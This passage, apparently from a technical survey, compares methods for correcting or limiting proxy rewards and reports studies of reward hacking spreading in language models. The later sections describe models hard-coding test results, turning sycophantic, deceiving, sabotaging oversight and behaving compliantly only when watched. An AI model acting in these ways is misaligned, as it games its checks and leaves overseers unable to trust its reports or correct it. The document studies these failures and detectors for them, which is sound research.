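Suppose the proxy gives a total of 30 to a run that leaves a car on the slip road and 28 to a run in which the car merges. Under the formula, the probability that a person will prefer merging is only 12 percent. If people do prefer it, the method could bring that probability to 88 percent either by lowering the total for the stopping run to 26 or by raising the total for the merging run to 32.

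Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favour lowering, because they expect most exploits to come from transitions that the proxy overrates. They train the correction to minimise

misfit to the judgements + λ₁ × (squared corrections to both runs, where the proxy agreed with people) + λ₂ × (squared correction to the preferred run, where it disagreed)

The second term keeps the proxy reward unchanged where it already ranks runs correctly. The third term discourages the method from raising the preferred run's reward, so the method mostly changes the other run's reward instead. The weights on both terms shrink as the proxy ranks more pairs correctly, which eventually lets the method correct underrated transitions too.

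In the tomato task, the reference policy watered only some of the tomatoes, but people would still prefer its runs to those of an agent that stood at the sprinkler. Without the two extra terms, the method raised the reward for whatever the reference policy did, so the agent learned to copy it and never explored the remaining tomatoes.

### How many comparisons?

After two equal rounds of comparisons, the method did much better than all the alternatives except in traffic, where it tied with learning a reward from scratch. The two rounds took a total of 722 comparisons each for the traffic and tomato tasks, 3,042 for insulin and 12,482 for the epidemic. If a person took 30 seconds to compare two simulated epidemics, the epidemic task would require about 104 hours of work.

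Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues generated the judgements from the true reward, with some random errors, rather than collecting them from people. In the tomato task, a slight increase in errors made no difference, but performance fell when errors increased enough that a judgement previously right 90 percent of the time was right only 75 percent of the time. Random errors are also easier to correct than errors people share. If everyone prefers a run because it looks good on screen, more comparisons will reinforce that mistake in the reward.

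The alternatives included a visitation penalty, learning a reward from comparisons alone, and learning a correction without the extra terms or the comparison with a reference policy. Repair matched or beat them all by the end, and it beat the reference policy in all four tasks. The visitation penalty was a strong baseline because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the true reward to choose its formula and strength. In traffic and insulin, however, they gave it reference policies trained on only a few demonstrations, so those results don't show how well the penalty can perform with a good reference policy.

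Learning a reward from comparisons alone was unstable. After 1,800 comparisons in the tomato task, the learned reward favored being next to a tomato, and the agent stayed beside one instead of watering the others.

Reward repair didn't reach near-optimal performance in the tomato task when it started from a random proxy that carried no information about the goal. In the insulin task, an agent's performance eventually got worse when it trained on the repaired reward for much longer than the agents used during repair. A repaired reward can therefore still have exploitable errors.

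The process can also converge before the agent finds the best policy. Suppose the reference policy's choice is truly worth 5, the agent's choice 7, and a third option 10, but the proxy undervalues the third option. People prefer the agent's run to the reference run, and the proxy ranks the two runs the same way, so the method makes no correction. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the agent's policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free judgements of every relevant pair of runs, and it doesn't establish that the policy is the best available.

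### Two older ideas

Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats the proxy reward as evidence about what the designer wants. The designer presumably chose the proxy because it leads to good behaviour in the setting they had in mind, so the agent gives more weight to possible true rewards under which the proxy would have worked well in that setting. In a new setting, the agent can choose actions that are acceptable under all the likely rewards.

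For example, a designer might write a cooling reward for a building that contains only offices. Because the building has no medicines, this choice fits rewards that value keeping medicines cool and rewards that ignore them equally well. If the agent later controls a building with a medicine store, it can plan cautiously and keep the store cool in case it matters. But if the first building also had a store and the designer forgot to include it in the reward, the agent may infer that the designer didn't mind warm medicines. As Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note, the method assumes that the proxy already leads to nearly optimal behaviour, and the proxies they test do not.

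Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016, limit how hard the agent optimises. The agent starts with a base distribution of plans, such as those human operators would make, and ranks them by proxy score. It then picks a plan at random from the top tenth, in proportion to the base probabilities, instead of taking the highest-scoring one. No plan becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so if harm is never negative, expected harm can rise at most tenfold, however badly the proxy misjudges the plans.

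Suppose one plan in 10,000 causes a loss of 1 million, so the base distribution has an expected loss of 100. If the faulty proxy ranks that plan first, a maximiser chooses it and loses 1 million. A quantilizer that samples from the top tenth of plans has an expected loss of 1,000.

If proxy scores follow a normal distribution, sampling from the top tenth of the base distribution gives an average score about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean and allows at most a tenfold increase in expected harm. Sampling from the top hundredth raises the average to 2.7 but allows a hundredfold increase. This limit weakens if the agent samples each action separately. Even with the top tenth, a disaster that requires five particular actions in a row could become 10⁵ = 100,000 times as likely, so the base distribution should cover whole plans.

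### Discounting uncertain rewards

Another approach reduces the reward where it seems unreliable. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines two signs of unreliability: disagreement among several networks that estimate an action's value, and disagreement among the people who rate the action. Disagreement among the networks suggests that they were trained on too little similar experience. The reward counts less in training as disagreement increases.

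Singha reports up to 93.6 percent fewer cases of reward hacking in small grid tasks. But Singha simulated the human disagreement with three annotators, and the method assumes that the amount of uncertainty limits the proxy's error. That assumption fails for errors that all the annotators share. If they all think faster traffic is better, they will agree about average speed, and the agent will receive the full reward for blocking the slip road. Singha proves that the value estimates still converge with the discount, but this doesn't show that the resulting policy is good.

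*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* tested a related method, which uses several reward models together, on its language-model task. The method reached the highest proxy score of those tested but raised the true reward by only 0.15 over the reference policy, compared with 0.35 for the robust method and 0.54 for the visitation penalty. This result covers only one such method on one task, but it gives little support to the idea that disagreement between models reveals most faults.

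### What each method needs and gives up

| Method | What the designer must supply | If that input is wrong | What the method gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitation penalty | A good reference policy and a penalty strength | A weak penalty allows the exploit | Improvements far from existing practice |
| Robust training | The same reference policy and a value for r | Agents often did worse than the reference policy | Somewhat more true reward in three of five tasks |
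| Reward repair | Comparisons and a contrasting policy | Shared mistakes become part of the reward | Options that the proxy underrates |
| Inverse reward design | A list of possible goals and the original setting | The agent takes an oversight for a preference | Gains that any likely goal would count as harm |
| Quantilizer | A base distribution with tolerable harm | Existing harm can grow up to tenfold | Plans better than those people already make |
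| Uncertainty discount | Uncertainty that is high where the reward is wrong | Confident errors pass through | Good but unfamiliar actions |

Reward repair and the visitation penalty both use a reference policy. The penalty keeps the agent close to that policy, so a poor one limits the agent's performance. Repair only needs reference runs that contrast with the agent's, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that a randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well as their usual ones. However, the promise of doing at least as well as a random policy is nearly worthless, and operators could not let such a policy run a real cooling plant to collect examples.

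Staying close to existing practice limits improvement much more in some tasks than in others. In the insulin simulator, the robust method achieved nearly nine tenths of the improvement that Laidlaw and colleagues obtained by training on the true reward. In the epidemic simulator, it achieved about a tenth, and the version with known features achieved less than a quarter. These shares are approximate because they combine two sets of experiments. Reward repair performed nearly as well as true-reward training in both simulators, but it needed thousands of judgements, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could generate easily because they already had the true reward.

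## What carries over from one domain to another?

A theorem carries over to any domain that meets its assumptions. A trained safeguard, such as a policy that has learned to respect comfort limits in one cooling plant, may stop working in another plant or a different field, so it needs to be tested again there. Exploitation can also carry over, since language models that learn to cheat on one task sometimes start cheating on others.

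### When a theorem stops applying

Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of policies in a video game, a power grid or a shop, because its proof uses nothing specific to any of these domains. Most other guarantees require more assumptions.

| Guarantee | Assumption | How a plant or market can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning finds the best policy | The environment's rules stay fixed | A rival changes its prices in response |
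| Early stopping prevents a fall in true reward | The designer's angle covers the gap between proxy and true reward | The building starts to store medicines |
| Restricted networks keep grid frequency stable | Lines lose no energy and voltages stay constant | Real lines lose energy and real voltages vary |
| A visitation penalty limits the loss of true reward | The proxy has correlation r with the true reward under the reference policy | Drivers in another city behave differently |
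| A cap on cost limits the damage from exploits | The designer has listed every exploit | The agent finds another way to fool the sensor |

An operator may see no sign that an assumption has stopped holding. In the earlier motorway example, the new policy was sure to raise the true reward at a correlation of 0.8 but could lower it at 0.5. If an operator transferred the policy from a city with the higher correlation to one with the lower, average speed could look the same in both. The operator could discover that the guarantee no longer held only by measuring the true reward in the second city.

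A proof about a trained network can also depend on the simulator. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* certifies that a trained policy keeps a simulated house within its temperature limits, with a margin of 2.0 °C. The proof uses a Lipschitz constant, a bound on how much the network's output can change when its input changes by a given amount. This bound still holds when the same network controls a real house, but temperature changes also depend on the house, which may lose heat faster than the simulated one.

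Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues point out that a neural network still produces an output for a physically impossible state, and that it is reliable only within the range of its training data. Its output doesn't show whether a proof's assumptions still hold, so an operator who relies on the proof needs to check them separately.

### Why penalty weights don't transfer

The effect of a penalty weight depends on the units of the reward. Zhu and Chang say that the weight of 30 on their hotel agent's KL penalty depends on their revenue scale, and they don't claim that it transfers. If another hotel recorded its revenue in a currency worth a thirtieth as much, each sale would add thirty times as much to the reward, and a weight of 30 would have the effect that a weight of 1 had for Zhu and Chang's agent. With a weight of 1, that agent earned 0.9 less per available room than its competitor, a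 gap that the weight of 30 closed.

Converting the weight along with the currency solves this problem. A harder problem is that a requirement's shadow price, the extra resources needed to meet it slightly more strictly, differs from place to place. Suppose avoiding one degree-hour of discomfort takes 3 kWh in a well-insulated building and 8 kWh in a draughty one. An agent with a penalty worth 5 kWh per degree-hour will heat the first building properly and leave the second cold.

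Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, measured how much the choice between a constraint and a penalty matters in controlling buildings. They used model predictive control, so no learned policy complicated the comparison. One version treated the comfort range as a hard constraint, and the others added a penalty of w for each degree outside it. Chen and colleagues tested them in 30 training scenarios, covering six buildings in five climates, and then in 48 new buildings. The score adds up discomfort, energy cost and carbon emissions, and lower is better.

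| Treatment of comfort | Score, training buildings | Part due to discomfort | Score, new buildings | Part due to discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | 8.50 | 0.16 | 11.06 | 0.59 |
| w = 100,000 | 8.50 | 0.16 | 11.06 | 0.59 |
| w = 10,000 | 8.48 | 0.16 | 11.49 | 1.10 |
| w = 3,000 | 9.14 | 1.04 | 52.97 | 44.75 |
| w = 1,000 | 142.2 | 137.5 | 630.9 | 629.0 |

A designer who chose the weight that scored best in the training buildings would pick 10,000. In the new buildings, that weight scored 3.9 percent worse than the hard constraint on average and nearly doubled the discomfort. Only 6 of the 48 buildings scored more than 1 percent worse. The score was 11.6 percent worse in Phoenix and unchanged in Atlanta, Denver and Singapore. A weight of 3,000 scored 7.5 percent worse than the hard constraint in the training buildings, but in the new ones its score was almost five times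 the hard constraint's.

A weight of 100,000 was safe in both sets because it was above the shadow price nearly everywhere, but a penalty that large has the same effect as the constraint. The constraint isn't always better, though. The competition from which Chen and colleagues took their buildings gives comfort a weight of 0.6 in the score. When they recalculated the scores with weights below about 0.15, a well-chosen penalty did better than the constraint, by up to 28 percent, because perfect comfort no longer added enough to the score to make up for what it took away elsewhere.

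The weight did transfer to the competition's own hidden test buildings, where the penalty of 10,000 scored 0.01184 and the hard constraint scored 0.01185. Success on one group of buildings is therefore weak evidence that a weight will work on the next.

### Moving a safe policy

*Building2Building (2026)* reports that a policy trained in one building rarely transfers to others. It proposes training on a wide range of buildings that includes the target.

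Chen and colleagues trained policies that can run in a building of any size, because one small network controls each zone separately. They tested three ways of handling comfort on the first week of each of four scenarios that training hadn't included. With a fixed penalty, the policy never learned to keep rooms in the comfort range. A second policy had a projection layer, which replaces each action with the nearest one that a thermal model predicts will keep the room in range. This policy met the comfort requirement from the start of training but got worse as training continued, and a policy trained with a Lagrangian penalty overtook it.

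The longer comparison rests on two training runs per method, so the ranking of the methods could change. The projection layer also relied on a thermal model that the controller re-estimated from each new building's data. The procedure for building a safeguard therefore carried over, which may be a more realistic goal than a finished safeguard that works everywhere.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) takes a similar approach to overloaded power lines. A policy trained on a small simulated grid proposes an action, such as disconnecting a line. A shield then simulates the next step and blocks the action if any line would exceed its limit. Malik moved the policy and shield to a larger grid without retraining and reports that they generalised well. The shield doesn't depend on what the policy has learned, but it needs an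 accurate simulator of the new grid, which was easy to provide here because the grid was itself a simulation.

The shield helped on the small grid, but some runs still ended early, even though Malik describes it as enforcing safety whatever the policy does. In ordinary conditions, runs lasted an average of 188 of a possible 200 steps with the shield and 164 without it. The heaviest line load in a run averaged 89 percent of the limit with the shield and 92 percent without it. Because the shield checks only one step ahead, it can allow an action that leaves no safe action for the following step.

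Adding a constraint during training can make a policy less safe after conditions change. In *PowerZooJax* (2026), agents control batteries, solar panels and flexible demand to keep voltages within limits. Under training conditions, every method had almost no violations. The table shows the results under a heavier grid load.

| Method | Steps with a violation, per episode |
|---|---|
| No control | 0.93 |
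| Agents trained with a Lagrangian constraint | 0.83 |
| Hand-written droop rule | 0.33 |
| Agents trained without the constraint | 0.23 |

Under a heavier load, the constrained agents did hardly better than no control at all. This may be because, in an ordinary episode, they kept their estimated cost close to the permitted budget and used their equipment less forcefully than the unconstrained agents. All the rates are below one step per episode, so the absolute differences are small. But a designer who tested only ordinary conditions would have had no reason to expect the constrained agents to do worse.

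Some researchers transfer a model of the building's physics to support the policy. In *ADAPT*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict indoor temperatures and penalised predictions that violated a heat-balance equation. When they trained it on summer data from a simulated office and tested it in winter, its relative error for room temperature was 11.6 percent. Without the equation the error was 16.1 percent, and two other designs had errors above 40 percent. Yang and colleagues report that better predictions also led to better control after a change of season, and to fewer temperature violations after moves between Stockholm and Arizona. The equation doesn't cover humidity, so it doesn't protect against changes in humidity.

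### Cheating that spreads between tasks

With language models, a designer may also carry proxy exploitation from one domain to another without meaning to.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained language models to exploit a reward model, a network that scores answers in place of a person. One exploit was code gaming, such as writing the expected test results into a program instead of solving the problem. Another was sycophancy, here meaning giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees. Training on code gaming alone raised the rate of sycophancy from 36.2 to 58.7 percent, although the model received no reward for sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised the rate of code gaming from 4.2 to 28.3 percent.

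Training on code gaming had a large effect, raising sycophancy by around three fifths as much as ordinary training on the reward model, which raised it to about 72 percent. But Beigi and colleagues set out to create an exploiting model, and rewarded it for evading a detector as well as for its score. The starting figure of 36.2 percent was also measured before any reinforcement learning, so part of the rise could come from further training in general. Training a model for equally long on code that it couldn't game would help to separate the effect of gaming from that of further training.

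In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that learned to exploit its rewards in production training. According to Beigi and colleagues, the study found that such a model can acquire more strategic misbehaviour, such as appearing compliant when monitored while pursuing other objectives when unobserved. Taylor and colleagues report in *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) that learning to exploit harmless tasks can also lead to misaligned behaviour elsewhere. If so, a developer can't judge an exploit only by the damage it does in the task where it appears.

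OpenAI's results are more mixed. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether narrow training makes a model broadly malicious, for example willing to recommend crimes to someone who needs money. Rewarding a model for bad advice in one field, such as car maintenance, had this effect, but reward hacking on real coding tasks did not, though it increased deception and sabotage of oversight.

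### Two explanations for the spread

Wang and colleagues argue in their survey of reward hacking that a model can learn a general strategy from shortcuts. The model learns to treat whatever evaluates it as separate from the task, and then looks for ways to satisfy the evaluator in other tasks too.

The OpenAI study compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after it learned to give bad advice, and found a pattern called a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern in the original model produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the retrained models suppressed them. This suggests that narrow training makes the model act more like a type of character it had already learned from human writing.

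The two explanations predict somewhat different behaviour. A strategy aimed at evaluators should appear mainly where something evaluates the model, while a change of character should also affect casual conversation. The coding result fits the first explanation better, because deception and sabotage of oversight increased without general malice, while the bad-advice result fits the second. Each explanation could be right for different kinds of training.

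Good behaviour can also spread. After training on insecure code had made a model malicious, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues removed the malice by training it on 200 harmless examples. They report that these examples need not relate to alignment. The spread of bad behaviour therefore seems easier to reverse than its breadth suggests, at least once the developer has noticed it.

### The same failure without any spread

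A model that exploits several tasks may not have carried the habit from one to another. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models in the AI safety gridworlds, small puzzles in which the model sees one reward and a hidden score measures what the researchers want. In one puzzle, the shortest path crosses a square that lowers the visible reward only when a supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28 on the visible reward and 13 on the hidden score, without training on the puzzle.

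Other results varied by model and puzzle. In a tomato-watering task, Qwen3-235B-Instruct earned the same on both measures. In a version of the boat race, Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps, while GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over one rewarded square. GPT-5-mini did badly on both measures, earning only about 9 of a possible 50 in visible reward. This looks more like poor play than proxy exploitation, although Çağatan and Zhao call it an exploit.

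They then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the puzzles. Before training, these models did badly and showed no such gap. After training on the supervisor puzzle, the largest model reached about 40 on the visible reward and 25 on the hidden score. In the boat race, the two larger models reached about 22 on the visible reward and 0 on the hidden score. Training worked well in a puzzle where the two measures are the same and the obstacles move between training and testing.

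Finer feedback on individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration and a longer memory didn't prevent the exploits. This is evidence that the same weakness can arise in several tasks, and that some fixes fail in more than one of them. Çağatan and Zhao didn't test whether training on one puzzle changed a model's behaviour in another, so the result doesn't show that the weakness spreads between tasks. Each puzzle had its own faulty reward, which alone could explain the result.

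### Detectors transfer less well

If exploitation can spread to new tasks, a detector that spreads with it would be valuable. Beigi and colleagues trained a detector, which they call an auditor, on the reward model's internal activity. It estimates the probability A that a high-scoring answer is genuine, and the language model then trains on

reward × A^γ

With γ = 2, an answer that the auditor rates 89 percent likely to be genuine keeps 79 percent of its reward, and one rated 21 percent likely keeps about 4 percent.

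An auditor trained to detect sycophancy could also detect answers that exploited the reward model's preference for length, and vice versa, with an AUROC of 75 to 77 percent. Transfer to or from code gaming was much weaker, at 55 to 62 percent, where guessing would score 50 percent. The next table shows how much exploitation remained when Beigi and colleagues used each auditor in training.

| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy (%) | Answer length (tokens) | Code gaming (%) |
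|---|---|---|---|
| No auditor | 72.4 | 347 | 61.3 |
| Sycophancy | 38.4 | 178 | 48.2 |
| Length | 42.1 | 162 | 51.6 |
| Code gaming | 54.8 | 246 | 19.6 |
| All three | 39.2 | 165 | 21.4 |

Even a poorly matched auditor reduced exploitation somewhat. But code gaming spread most strongly to other tasks, and its detection transferred worst. A developer who sees a model gaming tests therefore can't assume that a detector for test gaming will catch the exploits that follow in other tasks. Training one auditor on all three exploits worked almost as well as training a separate one for each, which is encouraging for exploits the developer already knows about.

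This method would be hard to apply to most controllers in buildings and markets. The auditor needs a reward model with internal activity to examine, but a reward equal to minus the electricity used comes directly from a meter reading, without such a model.

### Why a plant controller may have nothing to spread

All these experiments on spread used language models. The pricing, building and grid studies trained and tested each agent on one kind of task, so they could not have shown an exploit spreading from, say, pricing to heating. They therefore neither show nor rule out such spread in narrow controllers.

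There is good reason to doubt that a small agent trained for one task would carry an exploit over to another domain. Any exploit that one of Calvano and colleagues' pricing agents learns consists of numbers in its table of prices, which has no entries for room temperature or guest satisfaction. Luo and colleagues' cooling agent couldn't take on a different task without new inputs and outputs. A language model, by contrast, uses the same network and text format to write code, answer customers and set prices. Its training text also includes a great deal about cheating, so training on one task can strengthen a tendency that affects many others. Both explanations of how exploits spread require this kind of shared knowledge, which a small network trained for one plant doesn't have.

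Narrow controllers can still repeat each other's failures. If a company uses one faulty reward formula in a hundred buildings, each building's agent may discover the same exploit independently. If the company copies a trained policy instead, the copy includes the exploit, but the exploit works only if the new building has the same fault. For example, if an agent learned to rely on a thermometer that reads too low, the same settings would break the temperature limit in a building with an accurate thermometer, and staff could see it. High prices also collapsed among re-paired pricing agents, another sign that narrow habits can depend on the conditions in which they formed.

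Test gaming could more plausibly spread from coding to running a shop when the agent is a language model, because developers also train such models on code. The vending-machine results don't show whether this happens, since the models differ in far more than whether they learned to game tests. A cleaner experiment would train one copy of a model to game coding tests and another to pass them honestly, then give both the same simulated shop. If the first copy withheld more refunds or fixed prices more often, learning to game the tests would be the likely cause.
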